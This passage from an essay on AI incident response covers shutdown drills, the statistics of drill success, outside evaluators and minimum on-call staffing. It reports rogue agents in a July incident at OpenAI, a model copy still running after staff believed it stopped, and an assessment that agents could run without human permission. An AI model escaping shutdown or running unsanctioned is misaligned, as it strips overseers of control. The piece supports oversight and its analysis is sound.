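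An AI developer can check those assumptions with unannounced test alerts. A small group prepares a harmless run that appears to misbehave, then triggers an alert at a random time. Only that group knows about the test, and it must be ready to cancel the test if a real incident begins. These tests need few resources, but they wake people up. They should count toward Google's limit of two incidents per shift so that they don't cause the fatigue they are meant to detect.

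Live shutdown drills go further because staff actually stop a run. The organisers choose a run, name it to the on-call responder and then check that everything connected with it has stopped, including programs on outside services and other copies of the model. In July, OpenAI found a version still running after staff had reported that the whole family was off. Stopping a run on 10,000 chips for an hour would cost about $20,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and any work since the last save would be lost. It makes sense for a developer to practise on small runs first, but at some point it has to stop a large one. Otherwise its responders will stop a large run for the first time during an emergency, when they are least sure that managers will support them.

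### How many drills are enough

Twenty drills without a failure may sound convincing. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Drills without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
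| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A team that passes 20 drills in a row might still fail about one time in seven. Getting that figure below 5% takes 59 drills without a failure, or 93 if one fails. At one drill a month, 59 drills would take nearly five years, and by then most of the models and many of the staff would have changed. A developer can send 59 test alerts in a few months, but it cannot reasonably stop 59 large training runs. For live shutdowns, it will learn more from studying each delay than from calculating a success rate.

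The calculation also assumes that drills resemble real incidents. Fifty-nine perfect results on Tuesday mornings would be no evidence about Saturday nights.

Small samples also make changes hard to interpret. The invented company's score of 34 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate between about 71% and 93%, so a score of 36 next quarter would not be enough to show that the company had improved.

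Average repair time is even less reliable, as Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, argued in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021). He took real incident durations from several companies, randomly divided each company's incidents into two groups, and shortened every incident in one group by 10%. The improved group still had the longer average in about a fifth to two fifths of his simulations, depending on the company. In those cases, a manager relying on the average would have concluded that a real improvement had failed.

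A few very long incidents can distort the average length of a developer's incidents. Suppose a developer has ten incidents in a year, nine lasting 30 minutes and one lasting 20 hours. The average is 147 minutes. The next year all ten last an hour, so the average falls to 60 minutes even though the typical response takes twice as long. If the developer wants to know whether a new containment tool helps, it should time the step that uses the tool, in drills where everything else stays the same.

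### Outside checks and shared exercises

A company that writes, schedules and marks its own tests can make them easy without meaning to. The Frontier Model Forum mostly leaves testing to the company. It recommends written response plans, tested escalation procedures and early contact with outsiders who might have to help. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about certain serious risks, and they may use that information to improve their response plans. For near misses, the Forum prefers voluntary sharing to compulsory reporting, because companies may keep quiet if sharing a warning triggers a legal duty. This is a fair concern, but voluntary sharing lets a company leave out its most embarrassing failures. The Forum's brief also does not propose joint exercises or outside scoring.

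In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha explains that companies may do too little on their own because each pays the full cost of preparing to coordinate with others, while the benefits spread across the industry. He proposes commitments made in advance, shared procedures and permanent venues for coordination, drawing on nuclear safety and pandemic planning. *AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, found that existing response plans largely omit misalignment incidents, which suggests that a shared exercise should include them.

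The July break-in would make a good scenario for a joint exercise, because OpenAI took four days to connect Hugging Face's announcement with its own agents. Two companies that had practised together would have known whom to call and which details to compare. The exercise could test whether they knew this without either company revealing how its models work.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could check things that a shared exercise cannot. ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Anthropic had committed to having them and that Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Rein and Kaufman's exercise was a pilot for this kind of access, and the two groups expect future evaluations to be more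 transparent.

Evaluators need permission to see the evidence and enough time to check it themselves. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's separate investigation of the July attack and limited it to a single week of the agents' activity. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told the newspaper that the AI models doing much of the analysis were "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

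Outside assessments can also cover several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed whether agents inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR thought they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do so. That is a good reason to prepare, but an assessment of what agents might do does not measure how quickly a company would stop them. Embedded evaluators could measure this by choosing when to send test alerts and which runs to stop. They could then publish the scores without revealing how a monitor works.

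### Stopping runs when cover is short

US nuclear plants have a minimum number of operators for every shift. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule and pause its riskiest runs when too few responders are available. The developer would first define those runs, perhaps as training and hacking tests that use its most capable models. It might require two trained responders for each run, at least one with authority to stop it. If a responder fell ill, managers would have two hours to find a replacement. If they couldn't, the run would save its progress and pause.

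OpenAI already has part of what it would need for this. Raj reports that every research job using agents must have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead. The company could make on-call cover a condition of that approval, and Control Room could stop a job when too few people were on call.

The invented company had 22 understaffed shifts in the quarter. If it found replacements within two hours for half of them, the other 11 eight-hour shifts would each cause a six-hour pause, or 66 hours. For runs using 10,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, the pauses would cost $1.32 million a quarter, or about $5.3 million a year. Four more responders at $400,000 each would cost $1.6 million a year and might prevent most of the pauses. For an experiment using 500 chips, the same pauses would cost $264,000 a year, less than one extra responder, so the company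 would probably accept them.

These sums leave out the cost of finishing a model late, which may matter more than idle chips to a company racing its competitors. They may also overstate the waste, because other jobs could use the chips during a pause. Either way, the rule makes research managers bear the consequences of a shortage that would otherwise only slow responses.

AI developers have one advantage over nuclear plants. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so it still needs operators, while a paused training run can mostly be left alone. The rule suits services with customers less well, because a sudden stop could harm people who rely on them. For those services, a developer could instead refuse new high-risk uses until it had enough staff again.

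Responders working on a severe incident should not count towards the minimum, since they have no time for other alerts. Other high-risk runs would then pause while the team was busy, which would be expensive but prevent a second incident from starting unnoticed. The minimum would also have to rise with the number of agents, because more agents set off more alerts.

Managers could get around the rule by putting untrained people on the rota, moving a run out of the high-risk category, or granting exceptions. Some exceptions are sensible, such as letting a run continue for ten minutes until its next save. But exceptions can become routine, as they did when the US Navy let ships sail with lapsed certifications before the 2017 collisions. An AI developer should therefore have someone outside the research team approve each exception, and should publish how many it grants.
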